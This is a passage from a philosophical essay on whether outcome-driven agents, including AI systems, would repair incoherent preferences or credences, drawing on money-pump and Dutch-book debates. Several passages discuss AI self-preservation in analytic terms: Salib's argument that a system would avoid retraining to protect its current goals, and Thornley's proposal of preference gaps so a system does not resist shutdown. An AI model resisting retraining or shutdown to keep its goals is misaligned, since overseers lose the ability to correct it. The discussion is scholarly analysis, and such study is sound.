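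Carlsmith thinks the wish to be coherent can't be the main reason to do ethics. The plainest kind of consistency binds us whether or not we want it. Someone who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it will still do one or the other, however little they mind contradicting themselves. Circular preferences are different, because a person can act on them one choice at a time. Here the wish to be coherent can make a difference, but it competes with everything else the person wants. Carlsmith doubts that many people would accept the repugnant conclusion just to make their preferences transitive. He finds the wish for a tidy structure too dry and thin to matter much compared with suffering, death and joy.

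He is probably right about ethics, but even a weak wish to be coherent can change what our agent does. Without that wish, the agent preferred losing three cents to becoming the agent that stops with B. The repair would save it a cent, but it values A at 15 cents more than B, so the repair leaves it 14 cents worse off. If being coherent is worth more than 14 cents to it, this repair becomes better than no repair, as the other two already were. The agent then has a reason to repair itself whichever possibility it thinks of first. Unlike the wish to save money, the wish to be coherent gives it a reason to change its preferences even if it could avoid the loss by refusing the last trade.

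The wish still doesn't determine which repair the agent should make. All three would make it equally coherent, so they all become more attractive by the same amount. The agent still prefers each repair to one of the others, so it would have to pick one arbitrarily.

An agent can have this wish, like the wish for a tidy desk, without accepting coherence as a norm. If it did accept the norm, it would regard its circular preferences as a mistake and have a further motive to change them. But it would have the same trouble deciding how, because ranking A first, B first or C first would satisfy a requirement of transitivity equally well. The difficulty of choosing a replacement is therefore no reason to think that self-repair depends on a norm.

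## Preference incoherences that are cheaper to work around than to repair

An agent that wants to stop losing money to a trader can stop dealing with the trader instead of changing its preferences. A *workaround* is a change of policy that prevents a loss but leaves the incoherent preferences in place. If the workaround costs w and the repair costs c, an agent moved only by outcomes will repair itself only when c is less than both w and the expected loss, q × L. So an agent may leave an incoherence alone even when it knows exactly which repair it would make, either because the incoherence would cause no loss or because a workaround costs less than the repair.

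### What the theorems leave out

Writers on AI risk often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no such theorems. He went through the results that people usually cite:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about their four axioms contains nothing about losses, and neither does Savage's.
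- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only credences. An agent could have perfectly coherent credences and circular preferences.
- Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cited as a rigorous version of his examples, does concern dominated policies. But Wald assumed from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

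Omohundro believed he had derived expected utility from the need to avoid vulnerabilities. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that an agent without circular preferences must be able to rank all its options. The remaining case for expected utility rests on money-pump arguments, which aren't theorems because they depend on disputable assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the standard form of independence and continuity all require completeness, though his argument against circular preferences does not.

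Shah objected with a theorem about an agent that has a price for switching between any two situations and never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it began. If such an agent would pay to go from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand money to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah had already noted that an agent with a price for every switch has complete preferences by definition. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing only about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or left an assumption unstated.

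### The egg and the wedding album

An agent that must choose between two options will end up with one of them, even if its preferences are incomplete. It can lack a preference between them in two ways. The first is indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. The second is what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make you prefer it.

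Suppose an agent owns the egg and two dollars (A). It prefers A to the egg and one dollar (A-minus), but has no preference between either of these and the album with one dollar (B). It knows that a trader will first offer B for A, and then A-minus for B. Its preferences don't require it to refuse either offer, so it may accept both and end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

Its preferences don't require it to accept either offer, though. Gustafsson grants that a pump of this kind is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up with an egg and no album. Thornley adds that the agent can remove even the chance of a loss by following a policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, the policy rules out A-minus, so it keeps the album. It never preferred A-minus to B, so it gives up nothing it preferred by refusing.

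The policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent gave up X, and the policy now forbids Z because Z is worse than X. Forbidding Z would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Z to everything the policy allows. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to everything still available. It would have foreseen this and kept X.

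Circular preferences are not transitive, so the proof doesn't cover them. When the agent that ranks A, B and C in a circle faces the trader who first offers to go away for a cent, it can refuse that offer and then turn down B. The policy then forbids it to take C at the end, because it ranks C below B. It keeps A and loses nothing, but this time it has to act against a preference, because it prefers C to A.

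Gustafsson has a stronger pump for agents with gaps. It works on cautious agents, which refuse to risk a worse result when there is no prospect of a better one. The agent again starts with the egg and two dollars, and the trader makes up to four offers:

1. The trader will go away for one dollar.
2. The trader will go away for two dollars.
3. The trader will swap the album and one dollar for everything the agent has.
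4. The trader will swap the album alone for everything the agent has.

The agent reasons backwards. It might accept or refuse the last offer, because it has a preferential gap between the album and what it owns. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with only the album, which it likes less than the album and a dollar, and couldn't leave it with anything it likes more. So it would accept the third offer. It might also accept or refuse the second offer, so refusing the first could leave it with the egg and no money. To avoid that, it pays one dollar at the start, although it could have kept everything by refusing all four offers.

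Thornley's policy prevents this loss too. An agent that has turned down the album plus a dollar won't accept the album alone, so it can foresee that it would refuse the last offer. It would also refuse to pay two dollars after refusing to pay one. It can therefore refuse the first offer without risking this loss.

Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this rule, but he doesn't think it does. By the last offer, the album with a dollar is no longer available, and he can't see why having refused it should still matter. He may be right about what rationality requires, but we can predict that an agent will avoid the loss just by supposing that it follows the policy. Its preferences leave the choice open, so it needs some other way to choose, and remembering what it has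 turned down is hardly more trouble than tossing a coin.

### A contract about pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to fill them, because it misses out on gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* they imagine having to agree on a pizza. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They swap pizzas only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it.

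They could both do better by signing a contract. Suppose that over a hundred evenings they expect 30 final offers to replace mushroom with anchovy and 60 to replace anchovy with pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first kind of swap, and David agrees to allow the second kind whenever a coin lands heads. On average, they then get 30 fewer mushroom pizzas, 30 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas as before. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, choosing at random where necessary.

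The gain is real, but it doesn't require repairing the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell treat committing in advance and self-modification as interchangeable because both lead to the same swaps. By signing the contract, John and David change which swaps they make, but neither comes to like anchovy any more or less. Getting stuck with mushroom also depends largely on the vetoes. An agent with a preferential gap between two options doesn't have to refuse every swap between them, and if it accepts some, it needn't get stuck.

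*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this alternative with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent considers whole plans and chooses among those it finds acceptable. The rule is meant to let an agent have incomplete preferences without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. If the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that someone will offer anchovy and then pepperoni, it can plan to accept both offers.

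One critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only "frontloads" the change. After choosing a plan, the agent behaves much like one with complete preferences for the rest of that plan. This counts as a repair if preferences are only patterns in choices. Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose because he wants to model behaviour, suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes. But if preferences are judgements, the agent still judges neither the egg nor the album to be better. The difference could show up when the agent faces a choice its plan didn't cover.

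Someone might also argue that complete preferences are simpler, because an agent that has them doesn't need to track plans or the options it has refused. Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't favour one procedure over another, so a preference for the simpler one has to come from a further principle. An agent moved only by outcomes would care about simplicity to the extent that it saved computing time or prevented mistakes.

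Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge gaps in their argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd for a single agent, but it makes sense if a designer sets the preferences and the system then acts on them. John and David also need to expect the same offers. If David expected far more offers of pepperoni than John did, they might not find odds that suited them both.

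However, a designer might not want to complete a system's preferences. Thornley has proposed leaving gaps in them so that the system doesn't resist being shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting data on human preferences, in which people must pick one of two options even when they can't compare them. Designers who build gaps into a system on purpose are likely to oppose closing them, which makes the repair harder.

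### Paying a penny to avoid a tiny risk

Agents that violate continuity have even less reason to change. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any chance of death, however small, for the second candy bar. Continuity requires them to accept the chance if it is small enough.

Bales notes that nobody has found a way to inflict a sure loss on such a person. Gustafsson's argument comes closest. The person prefers one candy bar to any gamble between two candy bars and death. They also prefer two candy bars less a penny to one candy bar, so by transitivity they prefer two candy bars less a penny to any such gamble. They will therefore pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end, even as the benefit shrinks towards nothing.

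But the benefit never reaches zero, and the person thinks it is worth the penny. Bales gives the example of an AI system built to promote wellbeing that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to make this outcome even slightly less likely. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit for £100. The system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more to promote infinite value, and it would probably refuse.

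An agent like this has no outcome-based motive to repair itself, and may have a motive to resist repair. If the person's preferences came to satisfy continuity, the person would start accepting small risks of death for candy. By their present preferences, that would be a terrible change, and the pennies they saved wouldn't make up for it.

### What immunity is worth

Circular preferences expose an agent to sure losses, but Bales doubts that complete immunity to these losses is worth having. The argument for expecting such immunity is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, drop the less capable ones, and increasingly use AI to help. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make systems less exploitable.

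Bales replies that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that nobody attempts. To exploit an agent's circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone must know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral. Suppose the chances of these are 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 5, each given the ones before. The chance of exploitation is then 1 in 100, and if the agent would lose 1,000, the expected loss is 10.

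Even that overstates what the agent would save by becoming coherent. People mostly take advantage of each other through fraud, threats or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect anyone from these. If half the exploiters would switch to fraud and take just as much, the agent would save only 5 by making its preferences coherent.

The agent can also waste resources when nobody is exploiting it, like the driver who circles between three cities. Bales thinks this justifies only limited immunity, which is likely to arise naturally. For an outcome-driven agent, though, waste in everyday choices is the best reason to repair its preferences, because it happens often and doesn't depend on anyone's plans. The agent can also learn about this waste from its own records, without guessing what strangers might do.

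Bales weighs these savings against several drawbacks of tidying preferences. The effort could go into something else, such as understanding the stock market, which might protect the agent's money better. Working out expected utilities for every detailed possibility would also take more computation than any system could manage. An agent that only acts *as if* it had done the calculation would still need some way of arriving at the same choices. It can use approximations or a coarser picture of the world, but these have drawbacks too. Carlsmith also emphasized that the agent gives up a preference it cares about, and Bales worries about a successor that spends money on the wrong things.

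Company boards provide some evidence that well-adapted organizations can live with circular preferences. They face intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce such preferences. Bales infers that exploitation isn't a serious problem for them in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. Democracies may also end up with circular preferences as governments change, and many do well against their rivals. Boards can't rewrite themselves as easily as a program might, so we can't infer from their survival how hard a self-modifying system would try to remove circular preferences. But a board can avoid repeating a cycle within a meeting, without changing its members' preferences, by refusing to reopen questions it has already voted on.

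Greater intelligence might make coherence harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. An agent that notices more about the world can have more detailed preferences, and more of them can conflict. He considers this argument suggestive at most. He predicts that advanced systems will come closer to coherence than they otherwise would have, especially in situations that they often meet or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical that optimization will eliminate every agent open to sure losses.

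### Sticking to a plan

Looking ahead isn't enough to protect an agent with circular preferences. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works on agents that reason backwards, if the exploiter is persistent. Critics objected that this reasoning assumes the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) respond with a pump to which the objection doesn't apply.

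A *resolute* agent, which adopts a plan and carries it out, can escape both. When the trader first offers to go away for a cent, the agent can adopt the plan of refusing every offer and keeping A. But at the last offer, it will have to keep A even though it prefers C.

Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to follow a plan when you prefer not to. If the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, then at the last offer nothing counts in favour of keeping A. The agent made the plan to avoid paying the cent, but by then nobody is asking for the cent.

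Bales remarks that work on whether exploitability is irrational may not apply to prediction, because it may rely on assumptions that are true of rational agents but not of AI systems. He thinks the relevant results probably do apply. Gustafsson's objection applies only in part. An agent that accepts no norms won't care that following its plan is irrational. But if it does whatever it expects to bring about the outcome it prefers, it will take C at the last offer, and it won't treat its earlier plan to keep A as a reason to do otherwise. If it knows this about itself, it can't rely on the plan, and it will pay the cent after all. So an agent that accepts no norm may be less able to stick to a plan than a person who feels bound by their resolutions.

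A system that can rewrite its preferences can probably also solve this problem by adding a rule that blocks the last trade, so that it has no choice later. Clifton and a co-author observe that if you can bind your later self to an action that avoids a sure loss, you ought to do it, though what your later self does is then hardly a decision. An outcome-driven agent doesn't need the "ought", because it already prefers keeping A for nothing to paying a cent for A. It will add the rule if doing so costs less than a cent.

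Gustafsson replies that binding yourself is an extra option, which the original series of offers didn't include. We can imagine a case where the agent can't bind itself, or would need too many resources to do so, and therefore loses its cent. This is a good reply for his purposes, since he doesn't think it matters how likely such a case is. But the likelihood does matter for a forecast, and a system may be able to bind itself with few resources in most of the situations it is likely to face.

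Gustafsson also considers an agent that changes its preferences to fit its plan, so that it no longer prefers C to A. He counts this as a victory for the money-pump argument, and it is a repair rather than a workaround. Finally, an agent might dislike being money pumped. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, since by the time of the last trade the chance to keep A without paying is a sunk cost. His objection has no force against an agent that accepts no norm. Such an agent can still have the dislike, and an engineer could give it one.

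Self-binding has an advantage over repair. Suppose the agent blocks the last trade in this series of offers only, and next week a friend offers it C for A with no conditions. The agent can still accept and get what it prefers. If it had given up its preference for C over A instead, it would turn the friend down.

The same workaround applies to Allais's choices. If the player can lock Yudkowsky's switch after moving it, they pay one penny for something they wanted at the time and keep their preferences about certainty.

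But the agent needs a rule for every series of offers that could exploit it. If it meets many traders with different schemes, it will spend more and more time working out which trades to block, and a general rule that blocks too much will make it miss good trades. At some point the agent does better by giving up one of the preferences. That point might come quickly for an agent that trades all day in an open market, and never for one that meets a suspicious offer once a year.

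### Would a small repair be dangerous?

Some repairs may also put the agent's other goals at risk. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would often choose not to, because the improved system might have different goals and be better at achieving them. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves for the same reason.

In his example, developers reward a system for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It then considers retraining itself to make more paper clips. The retrained system might discover that casting clips is faster than bending them, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but this would be a disaster by the original system's values.

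Salib supports the example with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys anyway, because it had learned to value collecting them. A system that could read its own goals might copy them into its successor, but Salib notes that the goals of current systems are scattered over billions of parameters and very hard to interpret. He predicts that AI systems will recognize the danger before they can solve it, and will want to stop improving themselves until they can.

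Salib's argument concerns large gains in capability, and it isn't obvious that it applies to an agent that only wants to stop preferring C to A. He allows that some upgrades, such as moving to faster hardware, carry relatively little risk, though he thinks even these could lead to new goals. If the agent can find that one preference and change it without changing anything else, the repair doesn't create a more capable rival. The agent loses only that preference, and Salib's argument gives it no further reason to avoid the repair.

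If the agent can change the preference only by retraining, however, Salib's argument applies even to the smallest repair. Suppose the agent would lose 1,000,000 by its own lights if retraining changed its main goals, and it thinks the chance of this is 1 in 100,000. Retraining then carries an expected loss of 10, which equals the expected loss the repair would prevent. A workaround, such as a list of forbidden trades or a separate program that checks each trade, would leave the parameters unchanged. So for systems whose preferences are scattered in this way, the argument is a reason to expect more workarounds and fewer repairs.

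### How strong the motive is in each case

The ratings below are for an agent that cares only about outcomes, knows about the incoherence and can change its preferences. They are rough because the effort needed to repair an incoherence or work around it varies widely between systems. Circular preferences appear three times because the motive to repair them depends on how often the agent meets offers that exploit them.

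| Incoherence | What the agent loses if it does nothing | Cheapest workaround | Outcome-based motive to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent prices in everyday choices, like Alice's trades of apples and oranges | Resources, regularly, even without an exploiter | Checking every trade against all the others | Strong |
| Circular preferences, with frequent and varied offers | Money, repeatedly | A growing list of blocked trades | Strong, but it doesn't determine which preference to give up |
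| Circular preferences, with rare or predictable offers | A little money, occasionally | Refusing to deal, or blocking the last trade | Weak |
| Circular preferences among things it never has to choose between | Nothing | None needed | None |
| Allais's preferences about certainty | A penny or two, if someone offers a switch | Locking the switch | Weak |
| Gaps, as between the egg and the album | Possibly a dollar, and some missed gains | Never taking anything worse than what it has turned down, and committing to a plan | Weak |
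| Refusing any risk of a terrible outcome, which violates continuity | Nothing for certain; it pays small sums for reductions in risk that it wants | None needed | None |

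## Incoherent credences that never affect a choice

A system might have credence 0.6 that Bertrand Russell was left-handed and credence 0.5 that he wasn't, and never do anything that depends on which hand he used. Circular preferences can lose an agent money if a trader exploits them, but these credences do the system no harm as long as both are *idle*, meaning that they never affect what it chooses. If the system knew they were idle and corrected them anyway, it would need some motive other than wanting to choose better.

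An agent's incoherent credences can leave its choices unaffected because no decision depends on them, or because repairing them would not change which act is best. The agent's way of deciding may also lead it to act just as a coherent agent would, despite the incoherence.

### What a repair is worth

An agent can estimate the value of a repair from the decisions it would improve. For each future decision that might depend on the credence, let P be the chance that the decision comes up and G the improvement the agent expects in the outcome if it has made the repair by then. With c as the cost of the repair:

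value of repair = P₁G₁ + P₂G₂ + P₃G₃ + … − c

The earlier test of whether q × L exceeds c is the special case where the only decision that matters is whether to accept an exploiter's offers.

If nothing the system will ever do depends on Russell's handedness, every P is zero and the value of the repair is −c. Making the repair would waste the system's resources. If the repair required no resources, the system would have no reason to make it or to avoid it.

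The value is also −c if the agent faces decisions but the repair never changes what it does. Suppose the agent assigns −1 to carrying an umbrella and −10 to getting soaked. With credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, carrying the umbrella scores −1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = −1.1, and leaving it at home scores −10 × 0.6 = −6. If the agent changes its credences to 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are −1 and −6. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, they are −1 and −5. The agent takes the umbrella in every case, so neither repair changes the outcome. A repair of this size improves a decision only if the options' scores were already close.

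### Hedden's unexploitable agents

The basic Dutch book assumes that an agent with credence 0.6 that p is true and 0.5 that p is false will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if p is true. Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that the agent wouldn't pay that much if it chose by expected utility, because it would weight its gain if p is true by 0.6 and its loss if p is false by 0.5.

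If the agent buys a ticket on p at price x, it gains 1 − x if p is true and loses x if p is false. It will buy as long as 0.6 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x is not negative, so it will pay at most 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. By the same reasoning, it will pay at most 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455, for a ticket on not-p. The two prices add up to 1.00, which is what the pair of tickets returns, so the bettor who hoped to sell the pair for 1.10 makes nothing.

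The agent's price for a ticket on any proposition is its credence in the proposition divided by the sum of its credences in the proposition and its negation. The prices for p and not-p therefore always add up to 1, even if the credences don't. An expected utility strictly requires coherent probabilities, so Hedden calls the credence-weighted sum of utilities "schmexpected utility", which an agent can calculate with any credences it has.

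Hedden also describes a more thoroughly incoherent agent that no set of bets can exploit. In a version of his example, one of three people must have committed a theft. The agent has credence 0.7 that Ann did it and 0 that she didn't. It has credence 0 that Bob did it and 0.8 that he didn't, and the same for Carl. It has credence only 0.9 that one of the three did it, although that is certain. A bet that loses money if Ann is guilty can pay out only if she is innocent. The agent gives that no credence, so it refuses every such bet. It therefore never loses money if Ann did it, whereas a Dutch book must make it lose money whoever did it.

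When it bets on p, the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 behaves exactly like a coherent agent with credences of about 0.545 and 0.455. Switching to those credences would change none of its bets, so it would gain nothing. Other ways of making its credences coherent would change its bets. Take the earlier urn with six red balls and four black ones, and let p be that the next ball is red. The agent will refuse a ticket on red priced at 0.58, even though it is a good bet. But a coherent agent with credence 0.545 would refuse it too, so the agent misses out on a good bet because its credences don't match the urn.

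This loss is usually small. If a ticket's price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent chooses wrongly only when the price is between 0.545 and 0.6. Its average loss per offer is about 0.0015, half the square of that range's width of 0.055. For tickets that pay 1,000, the average loss is about 1.5 per offer, so a repair that costs 5 is worth making only if the agent expects at least four offers.

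One could object that this agent was never incoherent. Bruno de Finetti, who helped develop the Dutch book argument, defined a person's credence in p as the price at which they would accept either side of a bet on p. By that definition, the agent's credence in p is 0.545. Hedden sees no reason to give bets this special role when credences guide all kinds of behaviour. The dispute matters little for predicting repairs, because the agent either has nothing to repair or has an incoherence that no bettor can exploit.

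Hedden concludes that Dutch books can't show what is wrong with having credences in p and not-p that don't add up to 1, and the other arguments he considers don't convince him either. He thinks that unless such credences are impossible, we must accept the requirement that they add up to 1 as a brute fact about rationality, because it seems right. Someone who thinks that some contradictions are true might even break it on principle, by having credence above 0.5 in both p and not-p. If Hedden is right, an agent that cares only about results may have no reason to meet this requirement, and one that meets it anyway has probably accepted it as a norm or wants something other than better choices.

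### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, grants that Hedden's agent is safe from Dutch books but argues that it can still choose badly. In terms of the theft, he offers it a choice between two options with these payoffs:

| | Ann did it | Bob did it | Carl did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

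Option A pays more than option B whoever is guilty. A's payoff depends only on whether Ann did it, so the agent values it at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. B's payoff depends only on whether Carl did it, so the agent values it at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2. The agent therefore chooses B and gets less than A would have paid. Pettigrew points out that a Dutch book is bad for the same reason, since the agent would have done better to refuse the bets.

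His reply assumes that the agent scores each option separately and divides up the possibilities differently for each. If the agent went through the suspects one at a time for both options, A would still score 54.6, but B would score only 0.7 × 74 = 51.8. Its credence of 0.8 that Carl is innocent would play no part in this choice, and if it made all its choices this way, that credence would never affect what it chose. An agent that always uses the same list of possibilities will never prefer a dominated option, as long as it gives none of those possibilities negative credence and at least one of them positive credence.

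The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 has the same weakness if it is also certain that p is either true or false. It values a guaranteed 1.05 at 1.05, but it values a ticket that pays 1.00 if p is true and 0.99 if p is false at 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 1.095, so it prefers the ticket. But if someone offers it the ticket in exchange for the guaranteed sum, and it treats the swap as a single bet, it will see that it loses 0.05 if p is true and 0.06 if p is false, and refuse.

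Whether the incoherence does harm therefore depends on how the agent sets up its decisions. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cináed should bet on rain if he considers the combinations of rain and wind, but against rain if he considers rain alone. A system with limited computing time is likely to be in this position, because it will simplify each problem by ignoring whatever seems irrelevant, and different problems call for different simplifications. Such a system has an outcome-based motive to make its credences agree across simplifications. A system that always works from one detailed list has no such motive, but few systems would have enough computing time to do that.

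Pettigrew also proves that, when an agent scores options his way, incoherent credences are harmless exactly when they are coherent credences multiplied by a single factor no greater than 1. For example, an agent might halve everything, with credence 0.3 in p, 0.2 in not-p and 0.5 in what is certain. This halves every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent always chooses as a coherent one would and can't improve any choice by doubling its credences.

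Choosing by expected utility can also make an incoherent agent reckless. Pettigrew's Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and 0 that it won't, while Esther has 0.99 and 0. Only the ratio of the two credences affects the choice, so both would pay £99 for a ticket that returns £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks Dima could reasonably refuse because she thinks rain is very unlikely. She may lose £99, but she can't discover this risk from the calculation because she gives no credence to a dry day. She would have to look at the weather forecast to see that she has a motive to change.

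### Can a system tell which credences are idle?

The formula gives a clear result when every P is zero, but a system rarely knows which decisions it will face. Its operator might enter it in a quiz next year that includes a question about Russell. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 and a correct credence would improve the result by 100, the expected benefit of the repair is 0.01. If the repair would take computing time worth 0.05, the system should leave the credences alone.

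The system can also wait and make the repair only if the quiz comes up. Repairing now means a certain loss of 0.05, while waiting means only a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss. So waiting is better unless repairing late would lose more than 10,000 times as much. That could happen if the system has to decide in a fraction of a second, as a program driving a car might, or if the evidence will no longer be available. The system must also notice that the question has become relevant, which is hard if the credence affects its decisions only through other credences.

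Suppose a system has credence 0.6 that it will snow tonight and 0.5 that it won't. It thinks the road will close with probability 0.9 if it snows and 0.2 if it doesn't. Its credence that the road will close is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.64. If it calculates its credence that the road will stay open separately, it gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.46. The road credences then add up to 1.10, just as the snow credences do. If it had instead subtracted 0.64 from 1, the road credences would add up to 1, but 0.64 would still be 0.02 too high if the right credences for snow and no snow were 0.6 and 0.4.

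*Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* (Müller and Díaz, 2025) explains a similar point that the philosopher Mark Schroeder makes about beliefs. Mary wants a new pair of shoes and has no interest in how many moons Jupiter has. But a mistake about the moons could lead to other mistakes that eventually make it harder for her to get the shoes. She therefore has some reason to get the number of moons right, though it may be extremely weak. If it would take three further mistakes to affect her shopping, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of following from the one before, the chance that the first mistake affects her shopping is one in a million.

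Whether a general routine for correcting errors takes less work than deciding case by case depends on how much work the repairs and the sorting take. Suppose one credence in ten matters and each repair takes 5 units of work. Repairing only the credences that matter takes an average of 0.5 units per credence, plus the work of finding out which they are. Repairing every credence takes 5 units per credence, so it saves work only if the sorting takes more than 4.5 units per credence. This is unlikely for separate repairs, particularly since the system can wait and see which credences it needs.

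A general routine does better when it prevents incoherence from arising. A system could store its credence in p and calculate its credence in not-p by subtracting from 1. This would save memory and ensure that the two credences always sum to 1, even if nobody ever asked about p. But this approach works less well for larger sets of propositions. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, and storing a credence for each would take far more memory and computation than most of the system's decisions justify. So we should expect outcome-driven systems to have coherent credences about trivial matters wherever a sensible way of storing them ensures coherence without extra work, and to devote few resources to coherence elsewhere.

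### Kelly's argument from indifference

In his 2003 paper, Thomas Kelly objected to *epistemic instrumentalism*, the view that we have reason to believe what our evidence supports because doing so serves our aims. He used beliefs about trivial matters to argue that evidence gives people reasons whatever their goals are. Kelly doesn't care whether Russell was left-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He has no goal that a true belief about either would advance. But if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has strong reason to believe it, just as he would if he had been trying to find out.

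If Kelly is right, the system with credences 0.6 and 0.5 may have a reason to correct them even though the repair has negative value. But his argument is about what agents have reason to believe, and it does not show that the system would respond to evidence when nothing else is at stake.

Some instrumentalists reply that accurate beliefs are useful whatever one's goals are. Hilary Kornblith gives the example of someone choosing between two toasters, who needs true beliefs to work out which would serve their interests better. Worsnip objects in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals* that this explains only why following the evidence is useful in general. Suppose he comes across strong evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City. He has reason to believe this, although he knows he will never need the information. If only his goals matter, the general usefulness of following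 the evidence gives him no reason to do so when it clearly won't help.

This is a good objection to Kornblith's account of reasons, but a habit can persist even when it is useless. Whether a system keeps following the evidence in such cases depends on how easily it can make exceptions. A person who reads the number of unicycles will usually believe it and would find it hard not to. A system that can rewrite itself might be able to switch off its updating for any topic it considers useless, and would do so if this saved more resources than it used.

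Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replies to Kelly that evidence usually permits us to believe something but doesn't require it. Our evidence supports the claim that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper, but we aren't at fault if we have never thought about it. Worsnip answers that this works only until we consider the question. Once we ask ourselves how many unicycles there are, we have to form a belief or suspend judgement, and if the evidence is decisive, only the belief is acceptable. Similarly, a system could leave its credences about Russell untouched for years, but if someone asked it about Russell, it would have to give some answer, and it might then look at the evidence and settle on one coherent pair.

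Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, offer a version of instrumentalism that suits the outcome-based view particularly well. They compare reasons for belief to financial reasons. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it maximizes your expected financial gain, whether or not you care about money. Likewise, evidence gives you a reason to believe something on the condition that you want the truth about it, and this becomes your own reason only if you do. On this account, the evidence about Russell determines how the system should change its credences if it wants them to be accurate, but does not make the system want accuracy.

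Worsnip calls a view of this sort perhaps the best version of instrumentalism, but he doubts that it leaves anything special about reasons for belief, since we could equally define "counter-epistemic" reasons, which someone has only if they want to believe falsehoods. Someone predicting what a system will do needs to know whether it aims at true beliefs or false ones, but can leave open whether one aim is more rational, so his doubt is not a problem for them.

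Other instrumentalists rely on goals that the indifferent person doesn't have. Michelle Dyke appeals to the aims of the person's social group, while Steglich-Petersen and Christopher Cowie appeal to the aims the person ought to have. But a goal that a system merely ought to have won't change its credences.

### What people think about indifference

Kelly relies on readers sharing his judgement about Russell. Müller and Díaz tested whether ordinary people share it, in surveys of 189 and 301 people in the United States. Each participant read one of three stories. In one, a reliable friend who is obsessed with Delaware tells Nancy that its state beverage is milk, which she has no desire to know. In another, Francine walks past a sign saying which family donated a tree. In the third, Romy overhears that the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas, is Alfred Jules Ayer.

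Participants first answered true-or-false questions about the story, then rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). They tended to agree that the character ought to believe what she had heard, with average ratings of about 5.5 in the first survey and 5.6 in the second. Most people therefore seem to share Kelly's verdict.

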